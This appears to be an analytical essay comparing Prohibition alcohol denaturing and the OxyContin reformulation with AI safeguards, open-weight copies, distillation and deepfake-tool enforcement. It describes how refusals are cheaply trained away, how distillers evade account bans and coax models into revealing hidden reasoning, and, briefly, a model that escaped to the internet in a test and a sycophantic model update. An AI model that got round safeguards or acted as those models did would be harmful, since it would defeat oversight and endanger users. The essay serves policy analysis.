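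Poisonous additives had been controversial for years. Another Time article quotes Senator Edward Edwards, who called the policy "legalized murder", and Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, who replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was committing suicide. Most accounts say poisoned alcohol had killed 10,000 people by 1933. The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019) finds the number in a book by Edward Behr and notes that nobody seems to know how anyone arrived at it. The article still says the deaths must have run into the thousands.

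Bootleggers relied on industrial alcohol most heavily around 1926. The Director of Prohibition estimated that they still obtained 9 million proof gallons in the year to June 1930. A proof gallon is half alcohol, so this was 4.5 million gallons of pure alcohol, or about 6 percent of what Americans drank as spirits on Levine and Reinarman's figures. (The Commission called such estimates conjectural.)

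The Commission attributed the decline to stricter permits and better illegal stills. Time reported that 3,430 of the 3,864 stills agents seized in the northeastern states in 1929 were making alcohol from corn sugar. The figures came from the Prohibition commissioner, who wanted to show that industrial alcohol was no longer the main problem.

Denaturing made some liquor poisonous but did not make it stronger. It also raised the cost of every gallon that a bootlegger's chemist had to clean, which probably helped illegal distillers compete.

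### OxyContin after August 2010

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill holds a large dose and releases it over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, and many people snorted or injected the powder. Purdue stopped shipping that version on 5 August 2010 and, without telling the public, began shipping a pill that is hard to crush on 9 August. Purdue's motives were partly commercial. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* connects the company's renewed interest in such pills with tighter federal scrutiny of opioid makers.

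In national surveys, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Governments were also closing "pill mills" (clinics that sold prescriptions freely) and monitoring doctors more closely, so the timing alone does not show that the altered pill caused these changes.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse. Before the pill was reformulated, the share of people who misused it in a given year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the reformulation drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where misuse had been high, such as Rhode Island.

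Before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, there was almost no relationship between a state's OxyContin misuse and its heroin deaths, but from 2011 deaths climbed faster in the states with more misuse. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, though most states had misuse rates below 1% to begin with, so their drops were smaller than a full point. In the simplest version of the estimate, a state with earlier misuse one standard deviation above the average had 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, compared with an average of about 1.1 before the change. The result held when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, where the crackdown on pill mills was most severe, and when they accounted for misuse of painkillers in general.

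They also calculate that the new pill may account for as much as 80 percent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that the pill would have had no effect in a state with no OxyContin misuse.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) searched national data from 2009 to 2011 for the months in which the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths most likely turned. The most likely month was August 2010 for prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downward turn in the third quarter of 2010, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers a less likely cause.

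They then sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been high or low before the change. The trend in heroin deaths steepened most where both had been high. These states had many people looking for a replacement and many dealers who could supply heroin.

Neither study found that the new pill reduced total deaths in its first few years. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Their evidence for a one-for-one replacement is thin, since it rests on finding no clear shift in the trend of the combined death rate. Combined deaths grew more slowly after the new pill's introduction in three of their four groups, all except the one where both oxycodone and heroin had been common.

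Most users did not move to heroin. Both papers cite a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin misuse, in which about a third said they had switched drugs in response to the new pill. About 70 percent of those had switched to heroin, which is a little under a quarter of everyone surveyed. But heroin is deadlier than OxyContin, so even a minority switching to it could cause a large rise in deaths.

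The effect seems to have grown with time. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) followed the same states to 2017, by which time dealers were mixing fentanyl into heroin. A state one standard deviation more exposed to the reformulation had 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people.

Other researchers think this research overstates OxyContin's role. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) finds that many users moved to generic oxycodone, which they could still crush, and that misuse of generics predicts the later rise in heroin deaths much better than misuse of OxyContin does. It finds no significant effect of the new pill on opioid deaths, though it does not rule out that some users switched to heroin. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, by Graham, de New and colleagues, reports that some users switched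 to Opana ER, a similar prescription opioid, and that a further wave moved to heroin when Opana ER's maker changed that pill too, 18 months after OxyContin's reformulation.

Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia. The data fitted a shift towards illegal opioids starting in the third quarter of 2011, when total prescription opioid shipments peaked, better than one starting a year earlier, when the new OxyContin pill arrived. But the study covers only one state, and the national series turned in September 2010. Even the critics find that users who lost one opioid looked for another, so the dispute is mainly about how many heroin deaths to attribute to OxyContin.

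This is strong evidence of substitution but weak evidence for the iron law. The shift to heroin began with a change to a legal product, and it did not depend on heroin becoming riskier to smuggle. The price effect that favoured whiskey over beer therefore played no part in the shift.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

AI developers also change their products to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

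Many safeguards change what a model does with its knowledge without removing it. For example, developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. By then the model has already learned chemistry and biology from trillions of tokens of text, and that knowledge remains in its weights.

A developer can instead remove documents about a hazardous subject from the training data before training starts. The model then learns little about the subject, so users cannot get the information from it through persuasion.

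The difference matters most for open-weight models, because people can remove their safeguards with little effort. Researchers test a safeguard's resistance to tampering by counting how many steps of further training it survives, where each step adjusts the weights slightly. Developers often report that their new safeguards withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, when other teams attacked these safeguards, the best survived only several hundred steps. More durable safeguards tended to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

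Filtering dangerous text out of the training data has worked much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. They had much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered models but did as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, although it discarded many harmless documents.

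Filtering training data may not work on the largest models. GLM-5.2 has more than a hundred times as many weights, and larger models may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems* also reports that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The reason is hard to establish because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

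Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It does not give lasting protection against toxic language or knowledge of very narrow topics. Hacking, the ability that worried the US government in June 2026, is one of the hardest to filter out without making the model worse at defence, because a document that teaches a model to repair a software flaw usually explains the flaw. The makers of specially denatured alcohol had much the same problem, since their customers needed the product to keep working.

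Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model with a search tool might find such a document itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that never learned biology may also search the field badly, but nobody seems to have tested this on large models.

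Some researchers have proposed training models on false information about dangerous procedures, which is closer to denaturing. So far, models trained this way do not reliably apply the false information to new questions, and the training can make their answers on other subjects less accurate.

Even 10,000 training steps are a modest expense. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be harder. An attacker who has to collect expert material on biological weapons before a model can help has a much harder task than one whose model already contains that knowledge but refuses to provide it.

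### Copies with the safeguards removed

Purdue could replace its product almost completely. The old pill's share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4 percent in January 2011 to 0.6 percent that December, as pharmacies used up their stock. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace its product faster, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

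The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot remove copies of the old one that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

*Open Technical Problems* reports that there are thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. This figure shows how easy it is to publish an altered copy but not how many people use one, since a single popular copy could reach more people than all the others combined. Download totals would be a better measure of use, but still an imprecise one, because one download can serve a whole company and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

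Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, but it can raise the model's test scores. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 hazardous questions but refuses 30 of them. It scores 30, and a copy that never refuses scores 60. The copy looks twice as capable, but the original already contained all 60 answers.

Further training can also add abilities, so some altered copies are better at a particular harmful task than the originals. *Open Technical Problems* cites text models that people trained for malicious tasks, and reports that altered image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Platforms that host models have struggled to find and remove such copies.

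A developer can estimate before release how dangerous an altered copy might be. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and *Open Technical Problems* identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer published such a test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, already available to anyone, did about as well. Judging by this test, gpt-oss would have given an attacker little advantage over those older models, though Zhang notes that OpenAI thought the release could still add some new biological capabilities.

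### Whether enforcement produced the altered copies

Thousands of altered copies of open-weight models appeared while it was legal almost everywhere to publish, download and alter such models, and before the US government withdrew Fable 5. Their makers were not avoiding enforcement, which the iron law predicts will cause permissive models to spread. Many presumably just wanted a model that would not refuse their requests, some of which were harmless.

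A defender of the iron law could count safeguards as enforcement by the developer instead of the police, comparing refusals to denaturing and altered copies to the cleaned-up alcohol. The comparison is fair as far as motives go, but the costs are very different. A bootlegger had to clean every gallon, whereas one person can remove a model's refusals once and everyone else can copy the result. If that work cost $100 and 100,000 people downloaded the copy, the cost would be a tenth of a cent each, too little for the price effect to matter.

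Models therefore become more permissive because altering and copying them costs almost nothing. The iron law gives a different cause, which leads to a different prediction about what happens when restrictions end. Beer came back after Prohibition was repealed because the ban had suppressed it, but lifting the restrictions on chips, accounts and closed models would give nobody a reason to put the refusals back into an altered copy.

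Stricter safeguards might still increase demand for altered copies. A model that refuses many harmless requests gives ordinary users a reason to look for an altered copy that answers them. If this effect is large, models that refuse more requests should have more downloads of altered copies for each download of the original. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability and popularity, because people also make more altered copies of better models.

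Enforcement could also move people from monitored services to open-weight models, where permissive copies are easy to find. This is most plausible for people who already fear prosecution, such as those who make abuse images. It is less plausible for the programmers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026, since most seem to have moved to another Claude model. Hugging Face's download records could help show whether the order increased demand for permissive models. If it did, downloads of altered copies should have risen more after 12 June than downloads of the originals.

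## Whether enforcement makes AI use harder to detect

A model can become harder to detect without changing. If someone moves an open-weight model from a rented server to a home computer, its abilities and refusals stay the same, but the server company can no longer see that anyone is using it. A developer can also make a model much more capable while keeping it on servers where staff can read the logs. Evidence that restrictions make AI use harder to detect is therefore not evidence that they make AI stronger.

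### What authorities and companies can see

| What leaves a trace | Who can see it | How it can move out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Governments, through electricity use, inspections and mandatory reports | Smaller runs, or countries that require no reports |
| Chips | Manufacturers, distributors and customs | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad |
| Hosted models | The company whose servers run the model | Private computers, or a host that keeps no logs |
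| Accounts | The AI company | False identities and resellers |
| Outputs | Victims, websites and police | Private sharing |

Large training runs are the hardest to hide. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that a hundredfold increase in training would need as much power as the Hoover Dam generates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the methods that governments could use to monitor AI. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres received the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdles. Monitoring consumer computers and using chips that report their own location received the lowest grade, which is for methods without a working prototype.

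These grades measure whether the technology is ready, not whether anyone uses it well. Smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips past existing shipment controls. But the grades do show the limits of monitoring. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but nobody has a workable way to check what millions of people run at home.

Outputs are a partial exception. A phishing email has to reach its victim, even if the model that wrote it ran on a laptop with no internet connection. Police can therefore learn that the crime took place even if they never find the laptop.

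### Compute thresholds and small models

Because large training runs are easy to see, some laws use the amount of computing in a run to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each token and each weight that the model uses on it. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

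6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about a third of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, used all of its 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

A developer who wanted to avoid the extra obligations could stop training just short of 10^25. If many developers did so, a chart of models by training compute would show a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Nvidia similarly designed chips to fit each American export limit.

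There is little sign so far that developers are keeping AI models just below the EU's training compute threshold to avoid regulation. DeepSeek's V3 is well below the threshold, but DeepSeek had an obvious reason to economise because it was short of chips, and it released the model before the EU obligations took effect. Outsiders also have to estimate most developers' training compute, and an error of a factor of two would blur any cluster of models just below the threshold. Staying below it would not guarantee avoiding the obligations, because the EU can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

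The threshold has a more serious gap, which exists even if no one tries to avoid the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant. Training away a model's refusals takes too little computing to count as significant.

In a 2024 dissertation, Kembery predicted that thresholds would miss more and more models as development shifted from a few huge, visible models to ones that are small, hidden, augmented with other tools, decentralised and open-weight. By "hidden", Kembery meant dangerous models that nobody had reported, registered or licensed. Kembery expected this shift mainly because of rising efficiency, citing an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months.

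At that rate, five years would cut the requirement about 140-fold. A model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 7 × 10^22 in 2029. That is below even the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The estimate is uncertain, and its range of 5.3 to 13 months implies a cut of between 25-fold and 2,500-fold.

Part of the prediction has come true. Open-weight models now run on laptops, and small ones can do work that once needed large ones. But the open-weight models that came closest to the best closed ones in 2026 were not small. Most people who use GLM-5.2, for example, access it through a server. Kembery had warned that small models might reach a limit in what they could do and that their timing was unclear.

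The prediction also differs from the iron law. Kembery expected models to become harder to detect because they were getting cheaper to train, which would happen without any enforcement. If more AI use goes undetected in 2029 than in 2024, restrictions will not have caused all of the increase.

### Restriction without a supervised alternative

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, gives the fullest argument that restrictions themselves make AI use harder to detect. It predicts that if governments restrict access to open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies and turn to providers outside Western rules. It predicts less of this if governments also subsidise access to monitored servers, although people who want to avoid oversight would still leave.

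Its evidence is weaker than its argument. It quotes researchers who expected companies to evade chip controls, and cites a $160 million smuggling case as confirmation. The case shows that evasion happened, but not that the controls made AI as a whole less visible, because most Chinese companies kept using legal chips.

The growth of open-weight models is no better evidence that enforcement makes AI use harder to detect. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, but most appeared in countries where publishing and downloading them was legal.

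The paper also cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure combines suspicion with evidence, and there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. It also excludes any company that prohibited nothing, however much its staff used AI. Suppose 80 percent of a company's employees used a chatbot before a ban and 20 percent used it secretly afterwards. The company could count towards the figure only after the ban, although three-quarters of the users had stopped.

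Hidden use can grow even when total use falls. Suppose, in another invented example, that people send 1,000 harmful requests a month and companies can see 60 percent of them, so 400 are hidden. A restriction then moves users to less visible places, and companies can see only 30 percent. If the total falls to 700, the number of hidden requests rises to 490. If the total falls to 500, it drops to 350. The restriction has to cut harmful requests by at least 43 percent to keep the number of hidden ones from rising. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the visible share falls, but it does not estimate the total.

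The best causal evidence that enforcement makes people hide their AI use is still the rise in VPN searches and hidden Tor connections in Italy during the 2023 block of ChatGPT. But while a VPN hid an Italian user's location from OpenAI, the user's requests still went to OpenAI's servers, where the company could see what they asked.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 fits the paper's point about alternatives. Users who switched to another Claude model had a supervised replacement that was almost as good, and few of them had anything to hide.

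### Distillation after account and country bans

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train a competing model. A Chinese company that wants to distil Claude therefore has to hide both its identity and what it is doing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. The companies used proxy services, which resell access to foreign models. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service opened another.

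The ban on Chinese users probably made this mixing more effective. An ordinary programmer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude also has to go through a reseller, so distillers can hide among the resellers' many harmless customers. If Anthropic served China, most of those programmers would have accounts in their own names, and a distiller behind a proxy would be easier to notice. Distillers would still use false names, because they would still be breaking Anthropic's terms.

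Distillation kept growing after the February report. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* relays Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million, or about 1.6 million a day. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The higher count may partly reflect better detection, but the bans hadn't stopped the copying.

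Some of the newer methods are harder to recognise than a flood of artificial prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and collected the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. These requests look like ordinary use because people wrote them to get their own work done.

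If Anthropic looks for unusually heavy use, distillers should open many accounts and use each one lightly. Its figures allow a rough check.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Z.ai, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
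| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

Moonshot's accounts fit the prediction, but Alibaba's at their peak do not. The rates differ by a factor of more than 100, though the averages may be misleading because many accounts were probably active for only a few days. Monitoring for heavy use has not pushed every distiller towards lightly used accounts. Spreading requests across accounts also has limited benefit because Anthropic looks for similar prompts, shared payment methods and matching timing among them.

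Safeguards also influenced which model a distiller copied. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to collect Fable 5's solutions to hacking problems, but gave up because its filters spoiled so many of the answers. They switched to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the researchers chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They therefore moved to an easier target rather than a more capable one. GLM-5.3 was still good at hacking, so blocking them on Fable 5 delayed them at most.

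### Making each answer less useful to copy

A company can ban only the accounts it finds, so Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. This affects the accounts they miss too. The most valuable part of an answer is the reasoning a model writes out before it replies, because another model can learn from the individual steps. Both companies now show users a summary of that reasoning instead.

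*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 新智元, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of one base model on two sets of data. One set contained a stronger model's full reasoning, and the other contained only summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

Distillers responded by trying to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic describes one company that made more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a similar effort that began in early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning it was supposed to keep private, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

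In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. By then Anthropic was also asking suspicious users to prove their identity and had stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

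This is the strongest sign that enforcement against distillation can work, but Anthropic can only count the distillation it detects, so its figures would miss anyone using a method it doesn't recognise. The distillation that remains after a 90 percent fall may also be enough to be useful, since Anthropic's own research found that distillation can improve a model substantially with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A better test would be whether Chinese models released in 2027 fall further behind, although chip shortages could cause that too.

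OpenAI has also continued to ban accounts. According to 新智元, OpenAI removes whole networks of linked accounts, totaling thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the rate rose sharply in the summer. The number of bans is a poor measure of success because it rises both when OpenAI gets better at finding accounts and when distillers replace them faster.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. The US government also accuses Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes the government's advisory of 8 September, but notes that the disclosures don't show how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the benefit to Chinese companies as an open question,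 and points out that prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Google's Gemini.

If Anthropic is right, distillation also makes AI use harder to detect. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, a family that includes small open-weight models for private computers. Some of what Claude could do only on monitored servers may now be possible on a laptop that nobody monitors. Alibaba's reason for copying Claude was to have a better model, not to get around the bans, but the bans changed how it got access and made that access harder to trace.

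### Sexual deepfake tools

Distillers can stay hidden because they don't need to attract the public. People who offer tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent are easier to disrupt because the public has to be able to find them.

Many of these tools are small add-ons that teach an open-weight image model to depict one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 of them available for download, mostly on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. 96 percent of the add-ons depicted women, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

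In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were available on Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although the two counts used different methods. Many of the rest no doubt survive on private computers, where people who already had them can still use them. But anyone looking for a model of a particular woman for the first time lost the most convenient place to find one.

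The number of models that reappeared doesn't show how much people used them. Civitai had search, previews and a large audience, while a copy in an obscure part of another site may get very few downloads. Comparing monthly downloads of the same models before and after the ban would measure use better but still miss private sharing.

"Nudify" services, which alter an uploaded photo to make the person appear naked, depend even more on being easy to find. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that the service Crush got about 90 percent of its visitors from Instagram ads. In June, Meta sued the company behind Crush, accusing it of repeatedly getting around Meta's advertising rules. Meta said such advertisers disguise their ads with harmless images and replace blocked websites with new ones. A service can evade a filter this way, but it can't hide completely without losing most of its customers.

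MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfake videos, closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on stopped serving it. Its operators said they would not relaunch it. Some of its users surely moved to other sites and private groups, where what they share is harder for victims and researchers to see. The number of visible videos can therefore fall after such a closure by more than the number being shared.

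### Takedowns of piracy and attack sites

Studies of other illegal websites have come closer to separating the two. In June 2011 German police shut down kino.to, the country's leading site for pirated films. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, compared the browsing of German internet users with that of people in other countries to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. They found that the shutdown did little to reduce piracy, because users soon moved to other illegal sites. An earlier version of the study estimated that kino.to's users cut their piracy by about 30 percent in the first four weeks, while their use of licensed films rose by only 2.5 percent.

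The shutdown also split the audience of one dominant site among several smaller ones, so the police would have had to close more sites to achieve the same effect again. This is the best evidence that a takedown can make illegal activity harder to monitor and control, even though the films were no different.

Blocking many sites at once seems to work better than blocking one. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2020) examines three rounds of blocking in Britain. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, people turned to other pirate sites or VPNs, and legal viewing did not rise. Legal viewing rose after providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, and again after they blocked 53 in 2014. People could still find pirated films, but more of them decided the search was not worth the trouble.

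Attack-for-hire services are closer to the misuse of AI, because they let people without technical skill do harm. For a small fee, they flood a website with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018, an FBI operation closed several services at once and led to arrests, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks.

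A larger international operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the websites police seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. But the returning sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent. The effect lasted six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures made little difference.

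Visits to the seized services fell much more than attacks did. Most of the lost visitors may have been casual customers who had seldom attacked anyone, and the heavy users may have quickly found another service. If so, police deterred many people but prevented little harm. Some operators also left the business, which suggests that repeated closures wear sellers down even when each has only a short effect.

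If the results were similar for AI, many people would stop using a tool once it became inconvenient, while a smaller and more determined group would move somewhere less visible. Enforcement would then be useful where the main danger comes from casual users, as it may with nudify services. It would be much less useful against someone planning a biological attack, who has a strong reason to keep looking for another tool.

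The comparison also doesn't hold for anyone who already has a copy of a model. A customer of an attack service needs a working website for every attack, so closing the site interrupts them at least briefly. Removing an open-weight model from Hugging Face can keep it from new users but doesn't affect people already running it. It also takes away the download count that showed how many of them there were.

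## How the design of a restriction changes its side effects

Governments can try to limit the same AI capability with very different rules. They can restrict chips or finished models, cover a named product or a whole class of products, and punish people for having a copy or only companies for hosting one. They may or may not leave people a legal alternative. These choices affect how easily people can replace a restricted model and how much reason they have to hide the replacement.

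### The dispute of July 2026

Six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Stout points out that both accusations were about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not publishing weights. But some officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would follow.

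Nvidia's open letter opposed such limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face among more than a hundred signers. It summarises their side's argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that criminals will get open-weight models anyway, and everyone else can use them for defence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Amodei calling open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good. Anthropic wants safety tests to apply to any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

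Astral Codex Ten found this ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A mandatory test could then work as a ban on the most capable ones. If the test covers copies with the safeguards trained out, an open-weight model that is good at hacking can't pass.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees with the industry campaign that banning open models in general is "a terrible idea", but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". The government's new, nominally voluntary safety review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether.

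### Chips or finished models

Controls on an input tend to raise costs more for makers of stronger products. Precursor controls raised the cost of each milligram of fentanyl, so they gave traffickers no new reason to ship purer powder. Chip controls have a similar effect on models, even though smuggling may favour the most powerful chips. If the controls add $1 to the cost of an hour of computing, a model that needs ten hours for a task costs $10 more to run, compared with $1 more for a model that needs one hour. The controls therefore give developers a reason to make models smaller or more efficient, but not more capable.

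The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) wants the United States to control chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model know-how. It argues that controls at these chokepoints delay China's progress and raise its costs. In Lawfare, Khawam also limits the case for export controls to certain chokepoints. Customs officers can seize a server, but seizing one copy of a published file leaves the other copies in use.

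Buyers who lose an input look for another source. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and three colleagues on the "China Rule", American export controls from 2007. Imports of the targeted technologies fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies. If chip controls have the same result, they will eventually produce a Chinese supply that the United States cannot restrict.

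Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers adapt by improving their algorithms, though the evidence that scarcity speeds this up is weak. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may be true, but a control that only delays a rival could still give people time to repair software.

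The main advantage of restricting inputs such as chips is that they are hard to replace quickly. New chip factories take years to build, whereas users of a withdrawn model can switch to another in minutes. The main disadvantage is that all AI models need chips, so a control that slows a hacking model also slows a translation model.

### Named models or a class

The letter of 12 June named two products. According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department could in principle have put the models in a control category covering any model that met its description. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. China's bans on synthetic cannabinoids had the same weakness when they named one molecule at a time, and worked much better once they covered whole chemical families.

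Exempting some models from a restricted class, though, can push developers towards a form of release that is harder to control. In January 2025 the department created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the category excluded any model whose weights were public. A developer just above the threshold could therefore avoid needing a licence by publishing the weights, the one form of release that nobody can monitor or reverse. There is no sign that anyone did so for that reason, and Tech Policy Press reports that the department does not enforce the rule.

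The federal review seems to have the same gap. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy objects that publishing the weights is no reason to test it less strictly. The government had not published the review's framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October, so outsiders can't easily check what the review covers.

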